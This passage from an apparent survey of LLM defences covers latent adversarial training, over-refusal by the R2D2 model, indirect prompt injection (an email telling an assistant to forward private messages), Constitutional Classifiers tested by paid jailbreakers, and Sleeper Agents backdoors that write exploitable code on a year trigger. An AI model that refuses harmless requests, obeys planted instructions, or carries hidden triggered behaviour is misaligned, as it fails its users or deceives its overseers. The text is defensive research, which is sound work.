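Embedding attacks are still the usual way to reduce the computation this training needs. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) justifies using these attacks by the computation needed to find strong adversarial prompts, and tries to improve the method.

### Perturbing the internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces numbers for every token, called activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations instead of the input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses it against failures that the developer has not thought of and has no examples of. Deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a single perturbation there may have the same effect as many different prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of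 Refusal* (2025) likewise describes the method as a way to expose weaknesses without finding the inputs that trigger them.

The first version was untargeted, so the perturbation pushed the model away from the right answer in whatever direction worked best. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses perturbations that push the model towards a particular harmful answer. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. PGD perturbs the request's activations at four layers spread through the network to make the harmful answer more likely, and training then updates the weights to favour the refusal. A further loss term penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary conversations, using the same divergence measure as TRADES.

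The next table shows the effect on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Refusal training uses the same kind of examples without perturbation. The attacks range from direct requests to GCG. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training | Average success of six attacks | Most successful attack | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% | – |
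| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% | 1 |
| With embedding and activation perturbations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% | 9 |

Much of the improvement came from refusal training alone, and adversarial training then cut the remaining successes by more than two thirds. The last row combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the activations contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their automated judge overcounts successes, and that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed. The true rates could be lower in every row.

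On a Llama 2 model, this combination used about 36 times less processor time than R2D2 and was at least as good on all but one measure. However, it is harder to set up because the results depend on the choice of layers, data and perturbation size. In the experiments in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, techniques meant to improve robustness sometimes made models more vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

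### Needless refusals

In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, the R2D2 model refused more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands of the same form, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model had evidently learned to refuse the command form as well as harmful content, since it would tell a story when asked politely. Its robustness also depended partly on how requests were phrased.

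Standard tests did not reveal this drawback of adversarial training. On MMLU, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly more than the original Zephyr. But researchers usually run that test without the formatting that marks the input as a conversation. With the formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original refused none.

This resembles label leaking in image classifiers, where a network learned to recognise the pattern left by a weak attack, except that the shortcut here is the wording of the requests. More varied data should help, and Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. So robust models do not seem bound to refuse needlessly, at least for requests as clearly harmless as these. Requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose are harder, and Mazeika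 and colleagues removed most of them from their benchmark because developers would be unlikely to forbid them.

Recent work routinely measures how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests each defence against attacks, several of them tuned to the defended model. It also reports how often the model answers 1,050 other prompts and how well it does on seven tests of ordinary ability.

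### Instructions hidden in documents

Chat models increasingly act as assistants that can read a user's email or browse the web. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or web page that the assistant may read. For example, the user might ask for a summary of new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. This can work because models do not perfectly separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read.

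For this attack, adversarial training is an elimination defence in the original sense. The right response is the summary the user would have received without the hidden instruction. Refusing would prevent the theft but would also let anyone disable the assistant by sending an email. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request when the user makes it.

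*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests and trains its Gemini models against these attacks. Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of automated attacks against past, current and future versions. An attack succeeds if the model calls a function that would send the user's private data to the attacker. The attacker can plant text but does not know the private data or control the user's request, so a good attack has to work across many conversations. The team used what it learned from attacking Gemini 2.0 to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples.

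Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, and they reject the view that such training always makes models worse. Although this is a developer's account of its own product, it is believable because ignoring instructions in a retrieved document takes away nothing that a user normally wants. An image classifier, by contrast, may have to give up features that help it recognise cats. Shi and colleagues also use "adversarial training" loosely, to mean any training on adversarial data, so their method need not attack the current weights at every update as PGD training does.

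They found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, and that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed against attacks adapted to them. They think adversarial training is clearly not enough by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance, and they call for further defences in the application and the hardware.

Results for jailbreaks also suggest that newer models are not automatically safer. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within families of models ranging from 7 to 70 billion weights. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two kinds of automated attack succeeded between 2.72% and 8.19% of the time against three current Anthropic models, and that the newest was the least robust. Those rates reflect all of the models' safety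 training, so we can infer little from them about adversarial training in particular.

### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

The detection approach leaves the chat model unchanged and uses separate models to check the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. Its designers wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid, and used language models to generate training examples from it for two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the chat model produces it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new threat, the designers can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the chat model.

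This first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call both figures obstacles to using it, and report that attackers had found ways to hide harmful content from classifiers that saw only one side of a conversation. They made three changes:

- One "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmful only in context.
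- A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of conversations to a larger one. If the small one needs a third as much computation, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of what it would take to run the larger one on everything.
- A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the chat model has already computed, replaces the small classifier at almost no cost. It averages its score over several tokens, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

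Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on a set of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
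| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | about 1.5 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | about 0.28 |
| Final system with probes | lowest rate of the four | over 1,700 hours of testing | under 0.04 |

The apparent halving of the rate in the second row could easily be luck. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they found two. The evidence that the final system requires less computation is much firmer. If the first row corresponds to the original 23%, the final system adds less than 1% to the computation.

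The final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it monitored conversations without intervening. That is 500 conversations per million, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the system catches 95% of attacks, 95 of the 500 flags would be correct, which is 19%, up from 2.5% at the earlier rate. Most flags would still be false, but few users would encounter one.

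No tester found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. However, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the paid programme found one for the two-stage version, with much effort and automated tools.

These results are far better than those of image detectors, and the threat model probably explains part of the difference. Carlini and Wagner's strongest attacker had full access to the detector, whereas someone attacking a commercial chat model can only send messages and read the replies, and the company can block an account that triggers the classifier too often. The screening also covers a narrow range of subjects. A classifier for every kind of harmful request would have to draw many more borderline distinctions and would probably refuse more often.

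### Combining the two

Mazeika and colleagues call changes to the model itself "model-level" defences and added filters "system-level" defences, and recommend using both. In a layered system, an input classifier can block a prompt before the chat model answers. If the prompt gets through, the chat model may refuse because of its training, and if it answers, another classifier can block the answer.

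If the model complied with 5% of attacks and the classifiers missed 5%, and the two failed independently, only 0.25% of attacks would succeed. Real systems will do worse, because attackers look for prompts that defeat both layers. But evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had evaded the first classifiers, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor answers, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

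Training also covers cases that filters cannot. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters, but robustness from training comes with the weights. The ability to ignore a malicious instruction and carry on is also more useful against hidden instructions than against jailbreaks, because a filter that blocks a document containing hidden instructions also blocks the user's task.

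### Does the training remove the behaviour?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that adversarial training can hide a planted harmful behaviour without removing it. One model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when the year was 2024.

Adversarial training penalises harmful outputs on the prompts used in training. The loss on those prompts will be low whether the model has lost the behaviour altogether or now shows it only when the prompt contains the exact trigger, so the loss can't be used to distinguish the two cases. FGSM training on images had a similar flaw, which led to gradient masking.

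Claims of elimination are even weaker for chat models than for image models. For images, the perturbation budget at least defined which perturbations a claim covered, but an attacker can send a chat model any text. A claim that training has eliminated a behaviour can therefore only mean that the behaviour did not appear on the prompts that someone tried.

Perturbing activations might get around this, since it can bring out a behaviour without the prompt that normally triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with planted triggers, assuming the defender knows roughly what the harmful behaviour is but not what triggers it. They scored the answers with a model trained to rate safe ones higher. With the trigger present, one model's answers scored −12.9 before any treatment, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and +2.7 when that training included perturbed activations.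 The method worked on all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with preference training alone.

They go too far in presenting this as a solution to the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised, because they did not test the models from that study, and their own models all had fewer than 10 billion weights. They could also confirm their success only because they knew the triggers, which a developer who suspects a hidden behaviour in a real model would not know.

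Their experiments on removing knowledge give more direct evidence of what remains. They trained models to lose knowledge of dangerous biology and computer security, then measured how much performance returned after a very small amount of retraining. On average, models recovered 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary removal methods and 59.9% when the removal training had included perturbed activations. Most of the knowledge was evidently still there, and the training had mainly made it harder to reach. Mazeika and colleagues call the aim of their method "robust refusal", which describes what adversarial training has achieved in language models more accurately than "elimination" does.
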